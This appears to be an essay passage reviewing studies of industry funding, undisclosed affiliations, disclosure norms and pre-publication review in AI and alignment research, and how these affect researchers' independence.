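*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025), a study of AI papers in general, found that industry-funded papers were becoming more numerous and more influential. They were also more insular than unfunded papers and cited more recent work. Companies may be steering research towards their own interests. But they may also choose to fund people who already work on fashionable topics, so the pattern doesn't show that money changed anyone's findings.

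*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) examined a field in which academics have long depended on companies for data. Half of the prominent papers had ties to industry, often undisclosed, and those papers favoured certain topics. This is a warning for alignment research, where academics also study products they can't fully inspect. But alignment researchers have the advantage of being able to download a capable open-weight model and experiment on it, which social media researchers can't do with a platform like Facebook.

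Better funding disclosure would make it easier to measure company influence on AI research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* found that only 15.3 percent of the foundation-model papers it examined named both a funding agency and its country. Of the roughly 1,000 papers that disclosed the type of funder, about 85 percent had government money and 29 percent had company money, with some overlap. The mix could be very different among papers that didn't disclose the type of funder.

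Researchers also disagree about what they should disclose. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that most scientists know to report payments and shares, but practice varies for past funding, special access to data and collaboration with a company. By that standard, a professor who received API credits or early access to a model should mention it even if they received no money. The paper suggests that journals audit old articles for missing disclosures and that journalists routinely ask scientists about industry support.

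*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that an article on evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. The five included Meta's vice-president of AI research and co-founders of World Labs and Databricks. Many AI researchers would have recognised the names, but a legislator's assistant might not have. Maiya and colleagues, by contrast, list their Anthropic co-author's employer on the first page, so readers can take it into account.

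Publication review can threaten independence more directly than funding, because it gives the company a chance to stop or change a paper. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* states that academic partnerships typically require corporate approval before publication, but does not count how many do. Agreements vary widely. Anthropic's 2026 data-sharing pilot had a limited review, which was much better for researchers than a general veto. None of these studies documents a company suppressing an academic alignment result, though a successful veto would leave little public evidence.

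Publishing the data and code is only a partial safeguard. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* warns that companies can apply open-science practices selectively, making work look independent while keeping considerable influence over the findings. For example, a company might decide which records academics can see, then let them publish their analysis in full.

How much this matters depends on the research. Other mathematicians can check a proof no matter who paid for it, and anyone with suitable hardware can rerun an experiment on an open-weight model. A test of a closed model is harder to check, because readers have to trust that the company supplied the version it sells and did not influence the choice of tests.
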